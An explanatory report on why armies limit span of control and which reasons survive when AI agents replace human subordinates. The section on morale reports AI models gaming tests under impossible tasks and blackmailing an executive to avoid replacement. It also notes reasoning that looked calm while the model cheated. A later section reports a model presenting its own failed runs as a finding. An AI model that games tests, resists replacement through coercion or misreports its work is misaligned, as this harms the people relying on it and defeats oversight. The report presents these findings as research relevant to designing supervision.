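# Which Reasons for Military Span-of-Control Limits Depend on Human Subordinates

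## What span limits are and how the reasons for them can be sorted

Span of control is the number of subordinates or units that one supervisor directs without an intermediate leader. A sergeant who gives orders to three team leaders has a span of three, even if those team leaders have another nine people under them. Armies and emergency services usually keep the number between three and seven. When a leader has more subordinates than that, these organizations normally add a layer of leaders in between. Each layer in a chain of command is called an echelon.

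Officers and management writers have given many reasons for limiting span of control. Some concern the subordinates, including their morale, their training, who takes over when a leader dies, and who is responsible for a wrong. Others concern the leader, who can follow only so many things at once and may have seconds to decide. There was little reason to separate the two kinds while all subordinates were human. The distinction matters to someone who directs AI systems in place of soldiers or firefighters, because a limit based on subordinates' fatigue or fear need not apply to software, while one based on the supervisor's own attention may well still apply.

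### Width against depth

If every leader in a force of 125 units directs five subordinates, the units need 25 leaders, those 25 need five more above them, and the five need one commander. That makes 31 leaders in three echelons. If each of the lowest leaders directs 25 units instead, the force needs only five leaders and one commander, in two echelons. A report from a unit then reaches the commander in two steps instead of three, but the lowest leaders have less time for each unit. A leader with an hour to spare for subordinates can give 12 minutes to each of five units, or 2.4 minutes to each of 25.

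*Command and Control* (1996), a U.S. Marine Corps doctrine manual also known as MCDP 6, says that each added layer of command slows an organization's response because information takes longer to move up or down. Removing layers to speed up the response widens somebody's span. The Corps accepted an extra layer in its rifle squad. At the start of the Second World War, the squad had nine members, a leader and eight others with no grouping among them. Squad leaders often could not command eight individuals in combat, and the squad lacked the flexibility for small-unit fire and maneuver, so the Corps created the fire team of four. The squad grew to thirteen, but its leader now dealt with three teams instead of eight separate Marines.

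The best span also depends on wages. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* models both the wages of a hierarchy and the time it needs. In general, the best span widens toward the bottom. As saving time becomes more important relative to saving wages, the best spans at different levels become more similar, and they are equal if wages are ignored. This agrees with some empirical findings that spans widen downward in businesses and are more uniform in armies, where cost is a secondary concern. Part of the pattern of spans can therefore be explained without the psychology of leaders or subordinates.

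### How armies and emergency services state the limit

The best-known version of the limit comes from the British general Sir Ian Hamilton, who wrote in *The Soul and Body of an Army* (1921) that the average human brain "finds its effective scope in handling from three to six other ..." *Relationship in Organization*, by the management consultant V. A. Graicunas (1937), quotes the passage at length, including Hamilton's more practical reasoning about workload. Hamilton imagined a chief who divides all the work among heads of branches and delegates to them freely and properly. Two experienced heads would seldom need to refer anything upward, so the chief would not have enough to do. Three would keep the chief fairly busy, and six would give most bosses a ten-hour day. Hamilton warned of a politician who took over Munitions, gave seventeen subchiefs direct access, and nearly died of overwork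 from holding up the work of others.

Hamilton counted referrals, although his talk of brains sounds like psychology, and he set the limit where referrals fill the chief's working day. The number of subordinates therefore depends on how often they need something from their chief. Hamilton saw this and added that the smaller the responsibility of each member, the larger the group may be. Groups of three suit the top of an organization and groups of six the bottom. The rule also sets a minimum group size, because a chief with two capable subordinates is underemployed, though later users tend to forget this.

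Hamilton offered no measurements. *Span of Control* (Rogers, 1972), a US Army War College monograph, traces the rule to the history of military organizations and Hamilton's own experience, and adds that management theorists very probably took their fixed limits from military thinking. Businesses did not follow those limits closely. Rogers cites a 1951 survey of 100 large companies in which more than half the presidents had nine or more direct reports. Some of those companies may have been badly organized, but so many exceptions make it hard to treat a limit of six as a fixed property of the brain.

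The Marine Corps gives a slightly wider range, with a rule of thumb that one person can effectively command three to seven subordinates. Within that range, a higher number gives more flexibility, since three units allow more combinations than two. With too many units, the commander can no longer consider each one individually and begins to treat them as "a single, inflexible mass." The only remedy is to group them under intermediate leaders. The right number also depends on command style. Commanders who give detailed instructions and watch every element closely generally have narrower spans than those who set the aim and let subordinates work out the execution. A 2018 change to the manual only made its language gender-neutral.

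The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) discusses span of control in paragraphs 4-83 to 4-85. Much of the text matches the Marine manual almost sentence for sentence, including the reference to an inflexible mass, but it omits the manual's rule of three to seven. The only figure is in the epigraph, Hamilton's line about three to six other brains. The text still refers to "this situation-dependent range" although the paragraphs give no range before it, so an editor may have cut the number and left the phrase. Under current doctrine, Army commanders should therefore keep a span that they judge reasonable.

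American emergency services have moved in a similar direction. They respond to fires, floods and other incidents using the Incident Command System (ICS), a standard structure that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) teaches. FEMA's *ICS Feature* gives the firmer rule that a supervisor should have three to seven subordinates, and optimally no more than five. FEMA's *NIMS Management*, a page on the wider National Incident Management System (NIMS), still gives five subordinates per supervisor as the optimum, but only as a guideline, and adds that effective management "frequently necessitates ratios significantly different from this." The description of a picture on that page still gives the older range of three to seven. FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic* explains that the limit is meant to let supervisors direct their subordinates, communicate with them and manage resources.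 A supervisor whose span becomes unmanageable can appoint subordinate supervisors or redistribute people. FEMA's *Lesson 3*, which introduces the management principles, cites the third edition of NIMS, from October 2017.

### Reasons for having units and reasons for keeping them small

All three of the Army's paragraphs on span of control base the limit on what a commander can handle. The Army says the span should not exceed the commander's capability to command effectively, and that a fast-changing situation reduces the number of elements one person can supervise closely. It adds that too many units become hard to tell apart, and that the organization should let commander work without information overload, even when an enemy has degraded their communications. The Army weighs these reasons against the delay that extra layers of command cause. The paragraphs contain nothing about soldiers'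 morale, the death of a leader or who answers for a crime.

The Army discusses those subjects, or closely related ones, in nearby paragraphs. Paragraph 4-76 explains that organization gives soldiers a source of group identity, and that a command works best when its members belong to groups with high loyalty, cooperation, morale and commitment. Paragraph 4-79 describes how the chain of command fixes responsibility and authority at each echelon. Paragraph 4-68, on keeping headquarters running after a catastrophic loss, requires commanders to designate seconds in command and tell them of all critical decisions. The Army offers these as reasons for organizing soldiers into units under commanders, or for preparing a headquarters to survive, and they don't establish how many subordinates a commander should have.

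The two kinds of reason are easy to confuse. Group identity, for example, cannot alone explain a limit of five, because in the Marine manual's account a Marine may identify first with a squad, then with a platoon, then with a company, and these groups differ greatly in size. Responsibility doesn't explain the limit either, since a commander of 25 units can have duties as clearly defined as a commander of five, and either can have one designated second in command.

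Each of these benefits supports a narrow span only with a further premise about size. For example, loyalty might weaken once a leader has fifteen people to know. Perhaps nobody can honestly answer for the conduct of 25 subordinates, or a force with few echelons has too few people with practice in leading when its commanders are killed. These claims about people may be true, but each needs its own evidence, and none appears in the Army's paragraphs on span. Their absence is weak evidence against them, since doctrine is written to guide practitioners and seldom includes every reason for its guidance.

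Lyndall Urwick, a management writer who helped Graicunas formulate his paper, connected morale directly with span. *Span of Control* (Nickols, 2012) quotes a 1956 article in which Urwick argued that nothing "rots morale" more quickly than poor communication and indecisiveness, and that a superior with too wide a span produces both. In his account, morale suffers because too many subordinates overload the superior, so the limit still depends on the superior's capacity.

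### AI agents and the substitution test

Rogers sorted the influences on span into those personal to the executive, such as attention, knowledge and energy, and those external to the executive, which include the training of subordinates, geographic dispersion and the level of the organization. This division suits a manager who wants to know what can be changed, but it is less useful for asking what happens when the subordinates are no longer people, because it puts people's training in the same group as geographic distance.

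For this report, it is more useful to separate subordinate-side reasons for a narrow span from supervisor-side ones. A subordinate-side reason rests on a property of the people being led, for example that soldiers grow frightened and need steadying. A supervisor-side reason rests on the capacity or situation of the person leading, for example that a commander loses track of the eighth radio report.

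An AI agent is an AI model that works on an assigned task over many steps without instruction at each one, using tools such as search, databases or other software. It does not tire, and an operator can run several copies of it at once from the same underlying model. If one stops, the operator can start another, whereas an army that loses an experienced sergeant needs years to develop a replacement.

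The substitution test is a thought experiment to see whether a reason for limiting the span still holds when these AI agents replace the human subordinates and the supervisor, the task and the danger stay the same. For example, an intelligence officer in a headquarters under bombardment might have five analysts who read incoming reports and pass on what matters. The officer might keep the team to five because tired analysts miss things late in a night shift and someone must check on them. That reason disappears when agents replace the analysts. But if the limit exists because nobody can weigh more than a handful of findings before the next decision is due, it still applies, since the same officer is still working under bombardment.

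Supervisor-side reasons can still fail the test, because the officer's capacity stays the same but the load on it depends on what subordinates send up. Hamilton's six heads of branch fill a ten-hour day because of how often they refer matters to the chief, and agents might do so far less often, or far more. Researchers who study people controlling robots estimate the resulting limit as fan-out, the number of robots or agents one person can run at once. Replacing human subordinates with agents can also create reasons for a limit that were absent or mild in human teams. Copies of an agent may go wrong on the same inputs at the same time, which is called correlated failure, and a supervisor may then face all the errors together.

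### Workload, and needs that time cannot meet

The humanity of subordinates can narrow a span by giving the supervisor more to do. People need explanations and encouragement, they quarrel, and a new recruit needs watching. Graicunas tried to put numbers on one part of this burden. A supervisor named Tom who directs Dick and Harry must deal with more than two relationships, because Dick behaves differently when Harry is in the room, and because Dick and Harry have opinions of each other that matter when they work together in Tom's absence. For *n* subordinates Graicunas counted, at the most,

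- *n* direct relationships, one with each subordinate alone;
- *n*(*n* − 1) cross relationships between subordinates, counting each pair in both directions;
- *n*(2ⁿ/2 − 1) group relationships, in which the supervisor deals with one subordinate in the presence of others.

The total for *n* subordinates is *n*(2ⁿ/2 + *n* − 1), which comes to 6 for two, 44 for four, 100 for five and 24,708 for twelve. Graicunas concluded that a supervisor should have at most five subordinates, and most probably only four, except in routine work.

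Graicunas's totals deserve little trust as measurements because he had no way of weighting one relationship against another. Rogers objects that the theory leaves out how often or how severely each relationship matters. The exception for routine work is more instructive, since Graicunas allowed that a supervisor can control more subordinates when their work does not affect one another's. He gave the example of a British infantry division in the First World War, whose general had six direct subordinates, but three of these commanded uniform infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with one another. Replacing the people with agents may remove some of the relationships he counted, such as those that come from Dick's opinion of Harry, but not those that arise when two subordinates need the same road or file, because these come from the task.

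Having human subordinates can also create needs that no amount of supervisor time would meet. One way to identify such needs is to imagine a supervisor with unlimited time, who could answer every question, coach every recruit and settle every quarrel. If that supervisor were killed, a successor who had never led anyone would still be unprepared to take over. Unlimited supervisor time also might not turn forty strangers into close comrades, if closeness depends on the size of the group and what its members do for each other.

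This difference affects what the substitution test can show. Where subordinates' being human only adds to the commander's workload, replacing them with agents that need less attention lets the span widen gradually, and the increase can in principle be measured. Where it creates a separate need, the replacement may remove that need entirely or leave it in place, however little attention the agents take. Many reasons combine both. Personal accountability is the clearest example. More time would help a commander notice and stop misconduct, but a court that wants to know who gave an order still needs a person to answer.

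The table lists the six reasons and the assumptions behind each. It states the reasons in the form they would need to support a narrow span, including the premises about size that the Army's paragraphs leave out.

| Reason for a narrow span | Side | What it assumes about subordinates | What it assumes about the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morale and cohesion | Subordinate | They work and fight better in a small group whose members and leader they know | Can know and encourage only a few people personally |
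| Training, skill and familiarity | Subordinate | Their skills are uneven, and they need checking until practice makes them reliable | Must spend time on coaching and correction |
| Replacing leaders who fall | Subordinate | Some must be ready to take over, which takes earlier practice in leading | May be killed, hurt, absent or removed during the task |
| Personal accountability | Subordinate | They can choose to do wrong and can answer for it | Must know enough about each one's conduct to answer for it too |
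| The supervisor's attention | Supervisor | They send reports and questions that need a response | Can follow only a limited number of them at once |
| Decision time under danger | Supervisor | Some of their actions must wait for a decision from above | Must decide before the danger overtakes them |

Every row involves assumptions about both supervisors and subordinates, so the labels show which side each reason mainly depends on. The replacement of leaders is the hardest to classify because the supervisor is the casualty. It counts as subordinate-side because it requires a supply of subordinates who already have experience leading.

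Several influences on span belong to neither side. One is tactical flexibility. A commander with three units can hold one back while two attack, whoever or whatever makes up the units. This is a reason to have more subordinates until the commander can no longer keep them distinct, and to add an echelon after that. Another influence is communication equipment. In *Effective Span of Command and Control by Echelon*, Ford, Mullen and Christ (1998) included it among the factors they discussed with Army officers. A radio net that can carry only a few conversations limits the span of anyone who depends on it. Distance and the cost of employing supervisors matter too. The substitution test holds the task fixed, so it does not change most of these influences, although agents that exchange more data than people do could fill the same radio net sooner.

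Some human pressures instead make spans too wide. Graicunas noticed that people want direct access to the highest possible superior because it brings status and a chance of promotion, and that superiors add sections to their own command for prestige. An agent with no career to advance would not press for a place near the top, but its superior would still want a larger command.

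## Morale and cohesion

Fear gives soldiers a strong reason to hide or run, and armies have long relied on personal ties to keep them in place. Cohesion is the strength of those ties under strain. Military sociologists judge it largely by its failures, such as desertion, mutiny or troops killing their own leaders.

The morale argument for a narrow span is that a leader should be able to hold four soldiers together better than fifteen. Soldiers under fire keep going partly so as not to fail a few comrades nearby, and partly because a leader they know is facing the same danger. These ties take time to form, and nobody can form them with many people. In addition, only a few soldiers can see and hear a leader who is crouching behind a wall.

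This argument relies on both the tie between comrades, which calls for a small group, and the tie to a leader, which calls for a narrow span. An army could have one without the other. For example, a sergeant who directly commanded ten pairs of close friends would have a span of twenty, even though each soldier's group had only two members.

The U.S. Army's paragraph on group identity (4-76) does not specify a group size. Paragraphs 4-86 and 4-87 attribute mutual trust to familiarity and stable working relationships, and advise commanders to build their forces from units that habitually work together. This advice concerns how long people have served together, and thirty soldiers who have trained together for a year may well trust one another more than five who met yesterday.

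### The German army and the primary group

The best-known study of cohesion is Shils and Janowitz's *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (1948). To learn why the German army fought so stubbornly to the end of the war, they examined its social structure, Nazi attempts to raise its morale and Allied attempts to break it. They found that a soldier's relationships within his company, which they called his primary group (people bound by close personal contact), went far to explain why he fought, why he surrendered, and why he responded to some propaganda appeals and not others.

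Other historians, notably Fritz in his work on ideology in the Wehrmacht, give more weight to belief in the cause. An extract in Library of Social Science's *Great Authors on World War II* (2016) describes how the army's leaders used the Nazi idea of a *Volksgemeinschaft*, or people's community, to create national unity, and opened officers' careers to talent instead of birth. If such belief kept soldiers fighting, it could do so whether their leader had five subordinates or twenty. The two explanations are compatible, since close comrades can keep one another committed to a cause as well as to holding a position.

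Even if Shils and Janowitz were right about the primary group, their finding gives little support to a limit of three to seven subordinates. An American rifle company of the same war had roughly 125 soldiers, but its commander directed only a few platoons, each under its own leader. A bond across a company therefore involves far more people than any one person's span. Sociologists who studied infantrymen in combat positions found a much smaller group of two or more "buddies" who shared a dangerous spot. In a crisis, soldiers expected to put their commitment to these buddies ahead of their commitment to the wider organization. The groups in this research range from a pair to a company, and none matches the number of people a leader directs.

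Psychiatrists who treated American casualties of the Second World War also stressed the importance of the group. They described the typical breakdown as that of a frightened, lonely person who no longer felt part of something powerful. This is good evidence that isolation accompanies breakdown, but hospital doctors don't see the soldiers who lost their friends and carried on. Breakdown can also cause isolation, and success can make a unit close, so a link between cohesion and performance doesn't show which produced the other. To support a narrow span, a researcher would have to compare groups of the same size under leaders who directed different numbers of groups.

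### Marshall's claim about soldiers who did not fire

According to *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (Engen, 2011), S. L. A. Marshall claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that no more than 15 to 20 percent of combat infantrymen ever fired their weapons in battle. Marshall, a journalist who served as a US Army combat historian, blamed an inner resistance to killing and thought that only the crews of machine guns and similar shared weapons fought reliably. If this were true, a leader with twelve riflemen could expect about two of them to shoot and would have to urge on the other ten in person. That would be a strong reason to give each leader fewer riflemen.

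Marshall said the figure came from group interviews with soldiers soon after combat. Accounts of how many companies he claimed to have interviewed range from 400 to more than 600. The historian Roger Spiller calculated that Marshall could not have interviewed the higher number in the time available, and History News Network quotes Spiller's conclusion that the systematic data collection "appears to have been an invention." Marshall's wartime aide, John Westover, could not remember Marshall asking soldiers whether they had fired.

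*S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire* (Chambers, 2003) reports a similar account from an interview with Frank Brennan, who had escorted Marshall to the front in Korea in 1953. Brennan remembered Marshall sitting in a bunker with about half a dozen enlisted men for an hour or two, asking open questions and taking a few cryptic notes. He thought this worked well for reconstructing a fight, but the subject of firing came up only incidentally. Marshall claimed to have filled some 800 notebooks, but researchers have found only a few. Chambers concludes that Marshall's famous figure on firing was "probably a guess."

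Engen adds evidence from the British and Canadian armies, which fought the same enemy in the same places. Their weapons specialists interviewed officers and soldiers from more than 100 rifle companies between June 1944 and May 1945, and apparently found no widespread failure to take part. Canadian officers who filled in questionnaires after battle complained of too much shooting. On Makin Island in 1943, Marshall had also seen inexperienced American troops fire at anything that moved, but he left this out of the report because he already believed too little firing was the more serious problem. The Canadian evidence doesn't rule out that some American units fired very little, and a few wartime US Army reports did complain of this.

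Marshall's explanation would be doubtful even if the percentage were right. Each company described one action, so the interviews could not show whether the same men held their fire every time. A soldier might also not have fired because he saw no target, was too exhausted to act, or had been ordered to wait. Canadian infantry learned to hold fire until it would be effective, because an early shot gave away their position.

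The dispute leaves some of the argument for close leadership intact. Frightened soldiers can shoot wildly or fail to shoot, and a leader within earshot can correct both. A Canadian training article of 1944 told soldiers to wait even when "frantically excited", which is easier with a calm voice nearby. But this argument applies to the lowest-level leaders, whom the riflemen can see and hear, and has little bearing on a colonel with six battalions, who will seldom be in sight of any of them. Marshall also thought that a soldier kept going because a comrade was near, and that comrade need not be a leader.

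The morale argument therefore supports, at most, a narrow span at the lowest echelon, and the evidence for any particular number is poor.

### What changes when the subordinates are agents

Suppose a lieutenant under shellfire directs a team that searches drone video for enemy vehicles. If the analysts are human, the lieutenant may keep the team small enough to notice who is close to panic and steady that person. If AI agents do the searching, the shells still threaten the lieutenant, but there are no human analysts to panic. An agent doesn't need a familiar face nearby to keep working, and the operator can start another copy without first building a friendship between the two agents. This reason for a narrow span, in its human form, therefore fails the substitution test.

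Agents could still have some counterpart to morale if pressure changed how they worked. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories in which a character felt a given emotion, covering 171 emotion words, and recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged this activity and subtracted the average across all emotions to get a pattern called an emotion vector. Researchers can measure how active a vector is during other work. They can also steer the model, which means artificially strengthening or weakening the vector, to see whether behavior changes.

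One set of experiments gave the model programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In an example from Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the model had to sum a list of numbers impossibly fast. Activation of the "desperate" vector was low on the first attempt, rose after each failure and spiked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the general problem. It fell once the shortcut worked. Across similar tasks, steering toward "desperate" increased such cheating, and steering toward "calm" reduced it.

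In another test, closer to the fear of death, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the company's messages that another AI system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that the rate rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened "desperate" and suppressed "calm", and fell to zero when they did the reverse. The released version rarely behaves like this, but an agent can respond to a threat of replacement much as a desperate person might, even if it feels no fear.

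The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross doubt that these patterns should be called emotions. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and shifts motivation for a while, whereas in their view Claude's patterns affect its output in the same way as any other feature of the context. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that a model trained on human writing may inherit the relations between fear, anger and shame without having such states of its own. Better evidence of such states would be a structure that follows the system's own history and can't be explained entirely by the emotion concepts in its training text. The rise in the "desperate" pattern after each failed attempt does follow the model's history within a task, but a model that had only learned how stories about failing programmers go might show the same rise.

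The cheating matters to a supervisor whatever its cause, and so does the duration of the emotional state. Sofroniew and colleagues found no emotional state that persisted in the model's internal activity. The emotion vectors mostly reflected what was relevant to the current or upcoming text, although the model could keep track of an emotional situation by looking back at earlier passages. A supervisor might therefore help a struggling agent by starting a fresh copy without the record of failed attempts, which a sergeant cannot do for a shaken soldier.

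### Whether the number of agents matters

None of these experiments varied the number of agents per supervisor. The "desperate" vector became more active when attempts failed, a deadline was close or the budget of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) was shrinking. An agent with an impossible task would face the same conditions however many other agents its supervisor had.

The number of agents per supervisor could matter indirectly, because a busy supervisor takes longer to notice that an agent is stuck. Suppose a supervisor spends three minutes on each agent in turn, and a stuck agent makes a new attempt every two minutes. With five agents, the supervisor returns after 15 minutes and about seven attempts. With forty, the supervisor returns after two hours and about sixty attempts. If each failure makes cheating more likely, the wider span is more dangerous. In *Desperation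 in LLMs*, Sawtell-Rickson (2026) describes agents that seemed to grow desperate when he kept pushing them after repeated failures. This is consistent with the argument, but it is one user's anecdote about pressure and doesn't compare spans.

The delay in this example comes from the supervisor's limited attention, which the operator could address without narrowing the span. The operator could make every agent stop and report after three failed attempts. Software could also measure emotion vectors in all forty agents at once while they work, which Anthropic suggests as an early warning of bad behavior.

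Such monitoring may be more useful than having a supervisor read each agent's work closely. In some of the steering tests, the "desperate" vector increased cheating while the model's written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. A good sergeant can often see that a soldier is close to breaking, but a supervisor reading calm text might miss the problem even with only three agents to watch. These results concern one model, and newer models may behave differently, but the results give no reason to think that personal closeness to a few agents would affect them as it affects people.

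Hostile treatment of AI models is another possible counterpart to poor leadership. In 2025 Anthropic gave two Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. Roth's *Claude AI will end 'persistently harmful or abusive user interactions'* reports the company's statement that such conversations made Claude show "apparent distress." In October 2026 the company banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, effective 12 November. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) notes that the ban applies only to extreme cases with no discernible purpose and exempts ordinary frustration and dark creative themes.

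Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, opposes this approach. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he argues that AIs feel nothing, and that a model trained to think it may be conscious and owed protection could become impossible to control. EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft would not adopt similar measures.

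Neither position implies a limit on how many agents one person can supervise. A supervisor can refrain from abusing forty agents as easily as four, and can give them all the same civil instructions. Encouraging forty frightened people takes far longer, because each needs some of the leader's time. If Suleyman is right that welfare training makes agents harder to control, supervisors might have more checking to do, but that would take up their attention for reasons unrelated to the agents' morale.

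### Teams of people and agents

Many teams will replace only some of their people with agents, and the soldiers who remain will still be frightened and need a leader. Suppose a leader has an hour for subordinates during a long engagement, and each of four soldiers needs ten minutes. That leaves 20 minutes, enough for 20 agents at a minute each. Adding 20 more agents that also need a minute each would cut the time for each soldier to five minutes. The soldiers' morale therefore limits how many agents the leader can take on, even though the agents' own morale places no limit on the span.

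Soldiers may lose more of their leader's attention than this arithmetic implies. An agent's question stays on a screen until someone answers it, while a frightened soldier may say nothing. Under pressure, the leader may answer the agent's questions and neglect the soldier. Working at a screen can also keep the leader in a vehicle or bunker, out of sight of soldiers who would be reassured by seeing someone they know. One remedy is to assign the agents to a second supervisor. Another is to let them interrupt the leader only for urgent decisions and hold everything else for set times.

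Replacing soldiers with agents can also weaken the ties among those who remain. If agents replace two members of a four-person team, the leader has fewer people to encourage, but each remaining soldier has one comrade nearby instead of three. While the agents may need almost none of the leader's time, the two soldiers may need more than before, especially if one is wounded and the other is left alone with the agents.

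## Training, skill and familiarity

A new radio operator needs exact instructions, asks questions that a veteran would not, and makes mistakes that someone has to catch. The leader also has to train the operator by watching a few attempts at a report, explaining what went wrong and watching again. A leader can lecture thirty recruits at once but has to correct their mistakes more or less one person at a time, so each additional recruit adds to the leader's work.

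The U.S. Marine Corps advises leaders to fit their style to their subordinates' maturity, meaning their motivation, experience and willingness to accept responsibility. Leaders can give mature subordinates more freedom but need to direct less mature ones more closely. Since commanders who direct in detail generally have narrower spans, a leader of newcomers should have a narrower span than a leader of experienced subordinates. For example, a leader with ten hours a week for coaching and correction could take five recruits who each need two hours, or twenty veterans who each need half an hour.

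A limit of this kind should rise as people learn their jobs and fall again when replacements arrive. It should also be lower where people are least experienced, usually near the bottom of an organization. Hamilton, however, wanted the largest groups there because junior people have smaller responsibilities. Both effects can be real, and the balance between them depends on how much more coaching a new platoon leader needs than a brigade commander.

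Familiarity saves time even among skilled people. Between people with shared experience, a phrase or slight gesture can replace the detailed order that strangers would need. A commander who has worked with a subordinate for a year also knows which of that person's reports need checking.

### What Army officers said made command easier

In the 1990s the US Army considered widening its spans by removing layers of command. Ford and colleagues interviewed 55 officers for the Army Research Institute about what made command easier or harder. Eleven discussed operations such as the invasion of Panama, peacekeeping in Somalia and relief work after Hurricane Andrew. The other 44 discussed warfighting, mostly in exercises, and only two of them chose a Gulf War mission. Officers in the warfighting interviews each rated seven factors for one mission, from −3 (made command much harder) to +3 (much easier).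 The average ratings cover the 41 officers at levels from division down to company.

| Factor | All 41 officers | Battalion (9 officers) | Company (8 officers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit continuity | +1.88 | +1.89 | +2.00 |
| Individual characteristics | +1.68 | +1.56 | +1.13 |
| Technology | +1.27 | +1.44 | +1.00 |
| Organizational structure | +0.83 | +0.11 | +0.88 |
| Task characteristics | −0.27 | −1.00 | −0.63 |
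| External organizations | −0.51 | −0.67 | −0.13 |
| Complexity of environment | −1.68 | −2.67 | −1.38 |

Unit continuity covers the shared experience of leaders and staff and their familiarity with the unit's structure, its standing procedures and similar missions. Of 19 commanders who commented on their experience with subordinates and staff, 15 said it helped. Fifteen officers also said stable procedures made command easier. One commander, whose maintenance battalion had recently become a forward support battalion, had no stable procedures yet and found command harder.

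The comments on skill fit the training argument well. Above company level, 18 officers said good subordinate commanders made their job easier, and three complained of poor ones. No company commander said platoon leaders made command easier, and three said their platoon leaders' low skill made it harder. This is to be expected if inexperienced subordinates take up a superior's time, because platoon leaders are usually lieutenants in their first command. At division level, where officers rated the tasks as making command easier (+1.40), seven of nine explained that their units had learned those tasks in training.

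Fewer officers complained about the number of their units. Five brigade commanders had between six and eleven units each, and only one of them, who had nine, called the number a hindrance. The exception was in supply, maintenance and medical support, where two of three commanders of forward support battalions, each responsible for 12 units, found that the number made command less effective. But Ford and colleagues thought that the battalions' lack of a regular relationship with the units they supported did at least as much harm.

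These results don't show that continuity matters more than span, because the officers rated only the structure they had and didn't try commanding different numbers of units. A rating of +0.83 means that the existing structure helped, but it doesn't show how much a wider one would hurt. The ratings are also impressions of difficulty rather than measures of unit performance, and Ford and colleagues call the sample too small for definitive conclusions. "Individual characteristics" is especially hard to interpret because it combines the commander's own training and traits with those of subordinates and staff, so the comments on platoon leaders are better evidence about subordinates than the average of +1.68.

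Battalion officers gave the largest effect in the table, −2.67, to the complexity of their environment, which includes difficult terrain, unclear rules and poor intelligence. Better-trained subordinates can help a commander cope with these conditions, but neither training nor replacing people with agents would make the terrain easier.

### Teaching every copy at once

The intelligence officer under bombardment might notice that one of five human analysts keeps mistaking fuel trucks for missile launchers. The officer explains the difference and that analyst improves, but the others may go on making the same mistake. If agents read the reports instead, the officer can add a sentence to the written instructions that every agent loads at the start of a task, which takes a minute whether there are five agents or fifty. The human team was limited because teaching time grew with each additional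 subordinate, and this reason largely fails the substitution test.

Programmers already teach agents this way. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers supervising coding agents in sessions of about 40 minutes, and then analyzed 102 discussions on Reddit. Developers kept files of project rules for their agents and added to them after mistakes. One developer had the agents record every mistake in a file. Another, tired of writing the same review comments, built a program to check for those faults. A developer who revised the instructions after each milestone reported "compounding effects" across projects.

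This is good evidence that developers find written instructions useful, but it doesn't show how much time the instructions save, since Park and colleagues did not compare developers with and without them. An agent may also read an instruction and give it too little weight. One developer complained that this happened as the context (the text a model takes into account at each step) filled up. That developer preferred hooks, which are small programs that run automatically at fixed points in an agent's work, whether or not the model follows its instructions. An officer can drill human analysts but has no equally reliable way to make them run a check every time.

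An improvement shared by all agents may also help only with the tasks used to develop it. EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* (2026) describes a study in which language models revised agents' harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and task. The agents got better at the games used for development. On unfamiliar games, the average gain was 2.80 points (95% confidence interval −1.44 to 7.35), so the changes may have had no effect or done harm. Similarly, a rule developed for spotting missile launchers in a desert might mislead fifty agents in a forest.

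Copying also changes how a supervisor can get to know subordinates. The U.S. Marine Corps holds that Marines of the same grade are not interchangeable, and wants its personnel system to match each Marine's ability and temperament to a particular post. It also wants to keep people together, because stable units absorb casualties and replacements better. Copies of an agent with the same instructions, tools and memory are much closer to interchangeable. Their answers will still vary, since even one agent can answer differently when it repeats a task, but a supervisor can run a test task a hundred times and use the spread of results to predict what any copy will do. The copies may also share errors, so a replacement may make the same mistake as the copy it replaces.

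### What a skilled agent still needs to know

Even a skilled agent needs someone to supply the context of each task, such as the fact that a bridge fell last night or that this commander wants to hear about fuel before ammunition. Developers in the study by Park and colleagues did much of their teaching before the agent began, by writing a plan with the goal, the limits and a test for when the work was done. Some named the files the agent must not touch. Others had the agent question them until it had found the gaps in the plan.

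A supervisor gains much more from copying agents when their tasks are uniform than when every task needs its own explanation. Forty agents that each search a different hour of the same drone video can share one briefing, while forty agents with unrelated jobs need forty briefings, although another agent might draft them. Graicunas made a similar exception for human subordinates in routine work.

Briefing won't be enough if the agent lacks the skill to do the job. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested whether AI models can do its own work. In an October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards for human employees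 on average. People would still have had to find and fix the faults in the models' work.

GPT-6 Astra showed poor judgment about the task in a pilot experiment. It set a token budget so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 struggled to learn from examples. It received many samples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean one. The designer presumably knew the style already, so the comparison reflects familiarity as well as skill. It still suggests that giving a subordinate good examples can't always replace months of working together.

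Newer models also fell short in the next round. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A supervisor relying on that index would have expected to correct both about equally often. Models also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking an agent to grade itself is a poor substitute for outside correction.

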